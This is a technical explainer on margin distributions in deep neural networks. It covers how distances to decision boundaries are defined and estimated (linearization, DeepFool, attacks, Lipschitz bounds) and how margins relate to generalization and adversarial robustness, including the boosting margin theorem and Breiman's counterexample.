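# Margin distributions in deep networks and what they say about generalization and robustness

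## What a margin is in a deep network

In machine learning, the margin of a data point is its distance from the nearest point where a classifier changes its answer. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat has a small margin if a slight change to its pixels turns the label into "dog", and a large one if only a big change does. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s with linear classifiers, for which the distance has a simple formula and theory connects large margins with accuracy on new data. Margins are harder to measure in deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of computation before producing an answer. Nobody can compute the distance exactly in a large network, and there is more than one layer at which to measure it.

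Researchers measure margins in deep networks to predict, from the training data alone, how well a network will do on new data. They also want to know how far an input can move before the network misclassifies it.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier for n classes is a set of n functions, f₁ to fₙ. Each function takes the input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score, called a logit, for one class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

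*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). The distance from x to that boundary is the length of the smallest displacement δ for which fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ). For a correctly classified point, the margin is the distance to the nearest boundary between its class and any other class.

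A tie between two classes changes the prediction only if their scores are the highest. The nearest tie with the true class always meets this condition, because the true class has the highest score at every closer input. So we can consider a single decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

### The linear case and the support vector machine

With two classes and linear scores, the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, which can be written as w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The prediction is class 1 where this difference is positive and class 2 where it is negative. The boundary between the classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

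To get from x to the boundary, the difference has to fall to zero. Moving at right angles to w does nothing to it. Moving a distance t along w changes it by t||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w. The shortest route therefore runs straight along w, and its length is

|w·x + b| / ||w||.

If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the difference at the point (2, 1) is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The length of w is also 5, so the boundary is 5/5 = 1 unit away. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2).

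If a straight line can separate two classes of training points, usually infinitely many lines can. The support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1995, picks the separating line whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the line w·x + b = 0, so the method first fixes the scale by requiring |w·x + b| ≥ 1 at every training point, with equality at the closest ones, the support vectors. Elsayed and colleagues show in an appendix that the smallest distance is then exactly 1/||w||, so maximizing the margin means minimizing ||w||.

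Such a line is attractive because a new point that differs from some training point by less than the margin falls on the same side of the line as that training point. Statistical learning theory turns this intuition into margin bounds, which are upper limits on the error on new data.

### Output, input and hidden margins

In a deep network the boundary is curved, so the formula above no longer gives the true distance. Researchers mostly use the linearized distance, an estimate that treats the network as linear around the point.

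There is a second complication, which is partly one of vocabulary. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, complain that the literature uses the one word "margin" interchangeably for different quantities:

- The output margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. It is a difference of scores, not a distance in input space, and one run of the network gives it exactly.
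- The input margin is the shortest distance, in input space, from a correctly classified point to the decision boundary.
- The hidden margin is the same distance measured inside the network. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, cut the network at some layer, treat the layers before the cut as a way of producing features, and treat the layers after it as a classifier of those features. The hidden margin is the distance from the point's features to that classifier's boundary.

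Output and input margins are both zero at the decision boundary. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of methods for making networks robust, defines the boundary as the set of points where the output margin is zero. Away from the boundary, one margin can be large while the other is small.

The linear example can be written as a two-layer network. The first layer copies the input to h, and the second computes the scores 3h₁ + 4h₂ and 5. At (2, 1) the scores are 10 and 5, so the output margin is 5. Doubling every score raises the margin to 10, but it also doubles the length of the weight vector from 5 to 10, so the distance to the boundary is still 1 and no input changes sides. In the original network, multiplying the first layer's output by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the scores the same for every input, but it increases the point's distance from the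 boundary at the hidden layer from 1 to 10.

| Version of the network | Output margin | Hidden margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All scores doubled | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| First layer × 10, second layer's weights ÷ 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues point out that rescaling can also inflate the margin in any network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. They therefore divide each distance by the overall spread of the representations at its layer, which gives a normalized margin that rescaling cannot inflate.

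The input margin does not have this problem, but it depends on how distance is measured. The distances above are Euclidean. Work on robustness often measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). In that norm the example point is 5/7 from the boundary, since lowering both coordinates by 5/7 produces the tie. Margins can be compared only if they are measured in the same norm.

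### What an input margin guarantees

If the input margin at x is r, no perturbation shorter than r changes the network's answer at x. Suppose some shorter perturbation δ did change it. Then the true class's score would be above the highest other score at x and below it at x + δ. A neural network's scores vary continuously with its input, so the two would have to tie somewhere on the straight line between those points. That tie would be less than r from x, which is impossible because r is the distance to the closest tie.

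The guarantee applies only to x, so a large margin at a training image does not guarantee a large margin at a test image. It also requires the true distance to the boundary. If a search finds a boundary point 0.5 away, the margin is at most 0.5, but a better search might find a closer point.

An output margin alone does not determine how far an input can move before the prediction changes. A margin of 5 could disappear after a large change to the input or a very small one, depending on how fast the scores change with the input. Margin bounds for deep networks therefore tend to divide the output margin by an upper bound on that rate.

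### The smallest margin and the whole distribution

A training set of 50,000 images yields up to 50,000 input margins, and there is more than one way to summarize them. The support vector machine uses the smallest, as does *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper on gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps. The smallest margin is the right summary for a guarantee that has to hold at every training point.

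The smallest margin is a fragile description of a network because a single training point can determine it. Suppose 999 of a thousand training points lie 2 units from the boundary and one, a mislabelled picture, lies 0.01 away. The smallest margin is 0.01, the same as if all thousand points were that close. Jiang and colleagues call this notion of margin "brittle and sensitive to outliers" and work with the margin distribution, the collection of margins over all the training points. They summarize it at several layers by its median, its quartiles and two outer limits, leaving out the points that the network misclassifies.

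Another option is to average the margins. Mouton and colleagues take the mean over as many as 5,000 correctly classified training points. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) uses the expected distance to the boundary over the data distribution, which depends on the classifier and the data source rather than on a particular training set. An average can hide a few points that are dangerously close to the boundary. The best summary probably depends on whether one wants a worst-case guarantee or a prediction of typical performance.

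### Measuring generalization

The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is accuracy on examples not used in training. In 2018, Jiang and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All three were close to 100% accurate on the training images, but their test accuracies were 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, so their gaps were roughly 45, 29 and 15 percentage points. The network with the lowest test accuracy was trained on a set in which 20% of the labels were corrupted. Much of the work on margin distributions is motivated by the hope that margins on the training images can distinguish networks like these, which have nearly the same training accuracy.

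One way to test that hope is to rank many networks by margin and by test accuracy, then compare the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. This takes the number of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Suppose that test accuracy ranks four networks A, B, C, D and that margin ranks them A, C, B, D. Only B and C are in opposite orders, so the other five of the six pairs match and the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

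### Measuring robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Geometrically, it lies just across the decision boundary from a correctly classified point. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such examples in deep networks in 2013, and the examples turned out to be easy to make.

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that a network still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation of a stated size. These are the points that the network classifies correctly and whose input margin is larger than that size. Accuracy on unaltered test points is called clean accuracy.

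The RobustBench leaderboard lists the clean accuracy and robust accuracy of image classifiers. On its main CIFAR-10 track, an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. A network with standard training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so practically every test image it classifies correctly lies within that distance of the decision boundary. The top-ranked network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

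Nobody can try every perturbation, so these figures come from attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some of which use the network's internals and others only its outputs. A failed attack does not prove that no perturbation would succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. For example, the second-ranked entry has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack lowers it to 73.10%.

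### The question

Of the three networks that Jiang and colleagues trained, the most accurate tends to have larger hidden-layer margins than the least accurate but, puzzlingly, slightly smaller input margins. In 2023 Mouton and colleagues ranked networks within each of eight groups, 550 networks in all, by mean input margin and by test accuracy. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24, and in two of the groups it was negative.

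Later measurements gave similar results. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the distance from test images to the boundary depends much more on the training method than on test accuracy. Robustness also seems to come with lower accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's robust networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

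In linear models, large margins are associated with good generalization. But accurate deep networks give wrong answers after very small changes to their inputs. Both facts concern the distance to a decision boundary, so how can both be true?

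## How the distance to the decision boundary is estimated

Every input margin reported for a large network is an estimate, and how to interpret it depends on the method used. Some methods can only overstate the true distance, others can only understate it, and one widely used formula that takes little compute can do either.

### Why the exact distance is out of reach

The distance formula for linear classifiers has no practical counterpart for deep networks, as networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) illustrate. A ReLU network is a linear function once we fix which units pass their input through and which output zero, so the input space splits into regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. Inside each region, the boundary is made of flat pieces. One could compute the distance to the boundary in each region and keep the smallest, but a hundred units already allow 2¹⁰⁰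 patterns, or about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check.

Exact solvers represent the state of each unit by a yes-or-no variable and rule out large groups of patterns at once, so they don't have to check every pattern. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, put the practical limit of such solvers at about 100,000 activations (outputs of individual units), citing work from 2019. Even fairly small image classifiers can exceed this limit. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured margins in such classifiers, and their largest convolutional layers had about 512,000 outputs each.

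### The linearized distance

Elsayed and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the network with a linear function that matches it at the point x. Let i be the true class and j some other class. The gradient ∇fᵢ(x) lists how fast the score fᵢ changes with each coordinate of the input. For a small displacement δ,

fᵢ(x + δ) ≈ fᵢ(x) + ∇fᵢ(x)·δ,

and the same goes for fⱼ. The approximate scores tie when

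fᵢ(x) + ∇fᵢ(x)·δ = fⱼ(x) + ∇fⱼ(x)·δ.

If a is the gradient difference ∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x) and b is fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x), the condition becomes a·δ = b. The task is to find the shortest δ that satisfies it.

"Shortest" depends on the norm. The ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives the Euclidean length for p = 2, the sum of the absolute changes for p = 1 and, in the limit, the largest single change for p = ∞. For each norm there is a dual norm, ||a||\*, defined as the largest value that a·v can take when v has length 1. Here it is the most that the score difference can change per unit of movement. For any displacement, then,

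|a·δ| ≤ ||a||\* ||δ||.

Since a·δ has to equal b, the length of δ is at least |b| / ||a||\*. A displacement in the direction that changes the score difference fastest has exactly this length, so the minimum is |b| / ||a||\*. By a standard result, Hölder's inequality, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with q = p/(p − 1). The linearized distance is therefore

|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ||∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)||_q.

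The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. For a linear classifier, the gradient difference is the weight vector w, and the formula reduces to the exact distance |w·x + b| / ||w||.

Suppose the score difference is 3 and the gradient difference is (3, 4).

- In ℓ2 the norm of the gradient difference is 5, so the distance is 3/5 = 0.6. The shortest move takes 0.36 off the first coordinate and 0.48 off the second.
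- In ℓ∞ the relevant norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 3/7, or about 0.43. The move lowers both coordinates by 3/7.
- In ℓ1 it is the larger entry, 4, so the distance is 0.75. The move spends everything on the second coordinate, where each unit of change buys the most.

With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes j. The nearest boundary may belong to a class that doesn't have the second-highest score. Suppose class B trails the true class by 3 with a gradient difference of length 5, and class C trails by 4 with a gradient difference of length 10. The estimated distance is 0.6 to the boundary with B but only 0.4 to the boundary with C. Jiang and colleagues use only the second-highest class, which saves computation but can overstate the linearized distance.

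### Where the linearization goes wrong

The formula assumes that the score difference keeps falling at the rate it has at x. If the network is linear out to the estimated distance in every direction, the estimate is exact. Otherwise it can be too large or too small.

If the input x is a single number and the score difference is g(x) = 1 − x², the decision boundary lies at x = 1 and x = −1.

| Point x | Score difference | Slope | Linearized distance | True distance |
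|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −4 | 0.75 | 1 |

At x = 0.5, the slope gets steeper toward the boundary, so the estimate of 0.75 is too large. At x = 2, where the model predicts the other class, the estimate is also 0.75, but it is too small because the slope flattens toward the boundary.

The first row shows the more dangerous error. Where the slope is close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number and the estimate becomes far too large. At x = 0 it is infinite, although the boundary is 1 away. Functions that level off at their extremes can cause this error over a wide range of inputs. For example, if the score difference were tanh(x), which flattens out near 1 and −1, the boundary would be at x = 0. At x = 3 the value is 0.995 and the slope is only 0.0099, so the linearized distance is about 101, while the true distance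 is 3.

When Elsayed and colleagues use the formula to train networks for large margins, they add about 10⁻⁶ to the denominator and cap the loss to keep the computation stable when the denominator is small. These changes don't correct the estimate, though. If the denominator is 0.0099, for example, adding 10⁻⁶ leaves the estimated distance at about 101.

### Repeated linearization

One improvement is to move to the point where the formula puts the boundary, recompute the gradients there and repeat. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used this procedure in *DeepFool* to find adversarial examples. At each step, DeepFool computes the linearized distance to the boundary with every rival class, picks the nearest boundary and moves the input that far towards it. It stops when the predicted class changes. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, the algorithm then lengthens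 the total displacement by 2% to push the input across.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on several image classifiers and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023. The optimization method that Szegedy and colleagues had used gave 0.024, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of equal size in every coordinate, gave 0.12. This comparison is a little unfair because that method had to use one step size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, DeepFool's average was 0.0019, or about 0.2% of the image's length.

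Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as a heuristic that is very effective in practice.

The example 1 − x² shows one way DeepFool can overestimate the distance. From x = 0.5, where the true distance is 0.5, the first step goes to x = 1.25. The predicted class has already changed there, so DeepFool stops and returns 0.75 (before the final stretch), the same estimate as a single linearization. Mouton's variant can step back across the boundary. At x = 1.25 the score difference is −0.5625 and the slope is −2.5, so it steps back 0.225 to x = 1.025. This reduces the estimated distance to 0.525, and one more step brings it to about 0.5003.

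With more than one coordinate, the search can also settle on a boundary point that is not the nearest one. Take the score difference 1 − x² − 4y², whose boundary is an ellipse, and start at (0.6, 0.1). The single-step estimate of the distance is 0.42. Repeated full steps, with stepping back allowed, settle on a boundary point 0.31 away, but the nearest is 0.27 away. This happens because each step moves towards the boundary point that appears closest to the current position, and the method does nothing to stay close to the starting point. Very small steps allow the direction to be updated more often, and the search ends 0.28 away.

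Mouton saw the same pattern in real networks. The variant multiplies each step by a learning rate no greater than 1 and keeps the input within the range of valid pixel values. It stops when the distance has settled rather than when the network's prediction changes. On ten networks, with 500 training images each, it found closer boundary points at smaller learning rates but needed more steps.

### Searching with a general-purpose optimizer

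Another approach applies standard optimization software to the original definition, to search for the point closest to x where two classes have equal scores and every coordinate is within its allowed range. Mouton credits this formulation to Yousefzadeh and O'Leary and used it to study noisy training data. Because an exact tie is unattainable in practice, Mouton accepted any point where the two scores differed by at most 0.001.

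Estimating these distances takes a lot of computation. The study covered eleven network sizes, three random starts and three versions of the training set. Each network required a separate optimization for every pairing of 10,000 training images with nine rival classes. Mouton therefore ran 8.91 million optimizations for each of two image collections, using 240 processor cores.

The DeepFool variant takes less compute than the optimizer, yet in the test on ten networks it found shorter, and therefore more accurate, distances at every learning rate below 1. The optimizer also solves a problem with many local minima, so it can converge to the wrong one.

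### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Any point with a different answer puts an upper limit on the margin, even if it isn't the nearest, so every successful attack gives an upper bound:

- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the answer unchanged.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) refines DeepFool. According to Mouton, it restarts from random points and biases each step towards the original input, which is the pull that DeepFool lacks. It finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool but takes longer.

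The tightness of the upper bound depends on the search method. Mouton describes a study that searched for the boundary in ten random directions from each training point and averaged the distances. Each of the ten distances is a valid upper bound, but in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. For a flat boundary and a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the distance along a random direction is typically more than fifty times the true distance.

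A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. Suppose the difference between the true class's score and any other class's changes by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of movement in the input. If the output margin is m, the input has to move at least m/L before the scores can tie. In the example 1 − x², the slope is never steeper than 2 between x = 0 and x = 1, so a point at 0.5 with a score difference of 0.75 is at least 0.75/2 = 0.375 from the boundary. Together with the upper bound from the search above, this puts the true distance between 0.375 and 0.5003.

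For a deep network, a small L is hard to find. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a displacement gives a valid constant, but it is usually far too large, because few displacements are stretched by the maximum at every layer. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the best constant is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Some researchers instead design networks whose constant is at most 1 by construction. Others estimate the constant near x from randomly sampled points. This estimate is useful, but it is not a certificate, because the sample can miss the steepest point.

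Other verifiers allow each unit a slightly wider range of behaviour than it really has. If no perturbation within a given radius changes this looser network's prediction, none changes the real network's prediction either. The resulting lower bounds take less computation than exact solutions but can be far below the true distance. In 2024, Ngnawé and colleagues still described large image classifiers and large transformers as a challenge for such methods.

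| Method | Result compared with the true distance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized distance | Above or below | Fails where the slope changes or vanishes |
| Attacks and constrained optimization | Never below, apart from numerical tolerance | Can miss a nearer boundary point |
| Lipschitz certificates and relaxed verifiers | Never above | Often far too small |
| Exact solvers | Equal | Restricted to small networks |

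Most of the margins in the literature on generalization come from the first two rows. If an attack finds that points lie very close to the boundary, the finding is reliable, because a better search could only lower the estimated distance. Large margins estimated with attacks are weaker evidence, because the attack may have missed a closer point on the boundary.

### Distances at a hidden layer

The derivation of the linearized distance works just as well if x is not an image. To get a hidden margin, replace x with h, the network's representation of the image at some layer, and take the gradients with respect to h:

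|fᵢ(h) − fⱼ(h)| / ||∇ₕfᵢ(h) − ∇ₕfⱼ(h)||_q.

Jiang and colleagues use this estimate with the Euclidean norm. It takes little compute, even in a layer with hundreds of thousands of outputs. Iterative searches take much more. Mouton's margin calculations for 550 networks, with 5,000 images each, took about 14 days on one graphics processor, including roughly ten days for a single hidden layer per network.

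Hidden distances also depend on the arbitrary scale of a layer, as in the earlier two-layer example. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c, so multiplying a layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves every score unchanged. But this rescaling divides the formula's denominator by c, which multiplies every distance at that layer by c.

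To get the spread by which they divide each distance, Jiang and colleagues compute the variance of each coordinate of the representation over the training set, add the variances up and take the square root. They call the sum the total variation; Mouton calls it the total variance, which is the more usual term. In symbols:

normalized margin = distance / √(total variance).

Multiplying the representation by c multiplies every variance by c² and the square root of their sum by c. It also multiplies the distance by c, so the ratio of the distance to that square root does not change.

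Suppose the representations of four training points are (2, 1), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 3), and the score difference is 3h₁ + 4h₂ − 5. Each coordinate has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The point (2, 1) is 1 unit from the boundary, and dividing this distance by the square root of the total variance gives a normalized margin of 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the representations and the boundary are both scaled by a factor of 10, the distance becomes 10 and the total variance becomes 200, but the normalized margin is still 0.71.

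The normalization corrects for rescaling a whole layer by a constant, but a ReLU network also allows a single unit to be rescaled. Multiplying only h₁ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises the distance from 1 to about 1.25 and the total variance from 2 to 101, so the normalized margin falls from 0.71 to 0.12. Mouton says that the normalization only partially solves the problem of comparing layers and networks, and notes that representations can also differ in number of dimensions.

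### How accurate the estimates are

Mouton compared linearized distances with those from the DeepFool variant, using image classifiers from PGDL (Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning), a public collection of trained networks from a 2020 competition. Mouton tested ten networks from each of two groups, Task 1 and Task 4, with 500 training images per network. The DeepFool variant ran with a learning rate of 0.25 and 100 steps per image. At the points it found, the two highest scores differed by no more than 0.0001.

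In the input space, the linearized distance was too large on average for all ten networks of Task 1. For Task 4 it was close to the reference, with small errors in both directions. At the first hidden layer, the Task 1 averages were far too high for some networks and far too low for others, while the Task 4 averages were consistently a little low. Margins in Task 4 are about ten times smaller because its images use a smaller numerical scale, but this doesn't by itself explain the better agreement, since a change of scale multiplies the estimate and the true distance by the same factor.

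Mouton also plotted individual images for one network from each group. The two methods agreed on images very close to the boundary, and the linearized distance became less reliable as the margin grew, as expected, because the slope at x is a poor guide to the network's behavior far from x. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had also found the formula accurate only for small margins, but in their fully connected networks it consistently and severely underestimated the larger ones.

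The overestimates are more certain than the underestimates because the DeepFool variant gives an upper bound on the true distance. Any linearized distance above that bound must be too large. A linearized distance below it might be an underestimate, or it might be closer to the true distance than the bound is.

Errors like these can change the order of networks ranked by average margin, not just the numbers. (The more accurate distances nevertheless did little to improve predictions of generalization.)

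Attack-based distances are harder to check because nobody has the true values for networks of this size. Ngnawé and colleagues ran FAB on all 10,000 test images for a range of robust classifiers. For each network, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 in ℓ∞, then compared it with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack measures at that size. The two should be equal, and on average they differed by 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. This is reassuring about FAB as an attack, but a stronger attack could lower both the share and the robust accuracy.

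### When output margins rank points correctly

Running an attack on every new input is too slow for many uses, while an output margin costs one run of the network. An output margin isn't a distance, but it might still put inputs in the right order. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller output margin is also the one closer to the decision boundary. (They measure both margins from the class the network predicts, whether or not it is correct.)

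They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs with a cutoff on the output margin. Suppose a network is margin-consistent and we want to find every vulnerable input, meaning every input within distance ε of the boundary. We can set the cutoff to the output margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the boundary. Every vulnerable input then falls at or below the cutoff, and every other input falls above it. Conversely, suppose that the nearer of two inputs to the boundary has the larger output margin. For an ε between their distances, only the nearer input is vulnerable, but any cutoff that includes it also includes the other.

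A possible explanation for this property has two steps. First, because the last layer is linear, the distance from the final hidden representation to the boundary between two classes is exactly the difference in their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If those lengths are roughly equal for all pairs of classes, the output margin is proportional to the hidden margin at the last layer. Ngnawé and colleagues checked this step by replacing the output margin with the exact hidden margin, and no correlation rose by more than 0.04. The second step is less certain. They conjecture that the earlier layers approximately preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary.

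They tested 32 networks trained to resist adversarial examples and computed Kendall's rank correlation between output margins and FAB distances across each network's test images. These correlations compare images within one network, whereas the correlation of 0.24 that Mouton and colleagues found compares networks. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for the 13 CIFAR-100 networks and from 0.68 to 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. The other two CIFAR-10 networks had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43.

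Both exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins, though two networks are too few to establish a pattern. They do show that a network can be fairly robust without being margin-consistent. The one that scored 0.43 had a robust accuracy of about 64%, among the highest in the sample. Across all the networks, the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency either. It limits how large the output margin can be at a given distance from the boundary, but a point far from the boundary can have an output margin well below that limit.

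Ngnawé and colleagues set a cutoff on the output margin to catch 95% of the images vulnerable to a perturbation of 8/255. This cutoff also wrongly flagged 13% to 33% of the safe images in the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, and about 83% in the two exceptions, where the test is therefore almost useless. A small additional network, trained to predict the distance from the last hidden representation, raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. So the representation still contained some information about the distance that was missing from the output margin.

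All this evidence comes from adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test fragile networks, where practically every image is vulnerable, and they suggest that input margins may not mean much there. They also warn that very long training might destroy margin consistency. Such training tends to pull the representations of all images in a class towards a single point, and the information about an image's distance to the decision boundary lies in how far its representation still is from that point.

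Even in a perfectly margin-consistent network, output margins only rank that network's own inputs by distance to the decision boundary. The cutoff that caught 95% of vulnerable images was an output margin of 1.69 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another. An output margin of 5 would therefore count as safe in the first network and vulnerable in the second.

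## Theorems linking margins to generalization error

A margin theorem uses margins on the training set to bound the error on new data. These margins must be measured relative to a scale, because an output margin of 5 can be large in one network and small in another. The first influential theorem about margin distributions avoided this problem because it was about weighted votes, which have a built-in scale.

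### The boosting bound

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s, combines many simple classifiers, often decision trees. It trains them one after another, each time giving more weight to the training examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote.

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, set out to explain why AdaBoost's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. On a dataset of letters, the training error was zero after five trees, and the test error was 8.4%. As AdaBoost added more trees, the test error continued to fall, reaching 3.1% with 1,000 trees. The theory of the time predicted that so many trees would eventually overfit, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

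They attributed this to the margins, which were still growing. When the voting weights are scaled to sum to 1, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any other label, so it lies between −1 and 1. About 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after 100.

The theorem holds with high probability over the random choice of m training examples. In the form that Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, give, for every threshold θ > 0,

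test error ≤ (share of training points with margin ≤ θ) + Õ(√(d / (mθ²))).

Here d is the complexity of the base classifiers, for example their VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of trees. Raising θ shrinks the second term but puts more training points below the threshold, so the best θ depends on the whole margin distribution.

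The proof approximates the full vote with the average vote of N trees, drawn at random in proportion to their voting weights. On any given example, the probability that this average misses the full vote by more than θ/2 in a given direction is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). Bringing that probability below 1% takes about 150 trees if the margin θ is 0.5, and about 3,700 if it is 0.1. A vote with large margins is therefore close to a vote of a few trees. There are far fewer small votes to choose from, so one is less likely to fit the training set by luck.

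Schapire and colleagues admit that the bound is too loose for quantitative predictions. They offer it as a qualitative explanation of why test error keeps falling.

### Breiman's counterexample

In 1999, Leo Breiman tested whether large margins explain AdaBoost's success. If they do, an algorithm that makes them larger should perform better. His algorithm, arc-gv, is AdaBoost with a different rule for the voting weights, designed to maximize the smallest margin. It gave larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution, but its test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman concluded that "if we try too hard to make the margins larger, then overfitting sets in."

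Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 500 rounds of boosting and got the same result on all five of their datasets. Each cell below gives the value for AdaBoost first and arc-gv second.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
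| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

The last column is their answer to Breiman. He had tried to hold tree complexity constant by giving each tree 16 leaves, but such trees can have very different depths, and arc-gv chose deeper ones. Deeper trees make more specialized predictions, and there are many more of them to choose from. So d was probably larger for arc-gv, in which case the theorem doesn't predict a lower error. This explanation fits some datasets better than others. For the digits 1 and 7, the depths are almost the same, yet arc-gv's error is nearly twice as high.

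They then switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single test and so all have the same depth. Arc-gv's smallest margin was now larger than AdaBoost's on three of the five datasets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large as arc-gv's on all five. AdaBoost also had lower test error on four, mostly by small amounts. These results are compatible with the theorem, which depends on the whole margin distribution and not just its minimum. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a sharper bound than one that Breiman had based on the smallest margin, and suggested that the smallest margin may not be crucial.

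Reyzin and Schapire never found a case in which arc-gv had higher margins overall with base classifiers of fixed complexity, and they left open whether one exists. Later work on ensembles used another method to improve a margin distribution at fixed complexity, but test performance did not improve. This result counts against using the theorem as a guide to designing learning algorithms, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the error. That bound can fall while the error stays the same.

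### The same conflict in deep networks

Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, looked for Breiman's problem in convolutional networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted, and tracked the output margins. Because weights grow during training, Zhu et al. divided each margin by an estimate of how much the network can amplify a change in its input. They calculated this estimate by multiplying together the largest amplification factor of each layer.

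A network with 50 channels per layer (92,610 parameters) began to overfit after about ten epochs (passes through the training set), when its test error rose while its training error kept falling. The overfitting was visible in the margins. Small margins grew throughout training, while large ones grew for about ten epochs and then shrank, apparently because the network could fit the hard examples only by reducing its margins on the easy ones. The share of training points with a normalized margin below 9.8 followed the test error closely enough to show when to stop training.

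A network with 400 channels (5.8 million parameters) overfitted in a similar way, but this time all parts of the training margin distribution kept improving, so someone who looked only at those margins would have continued training.

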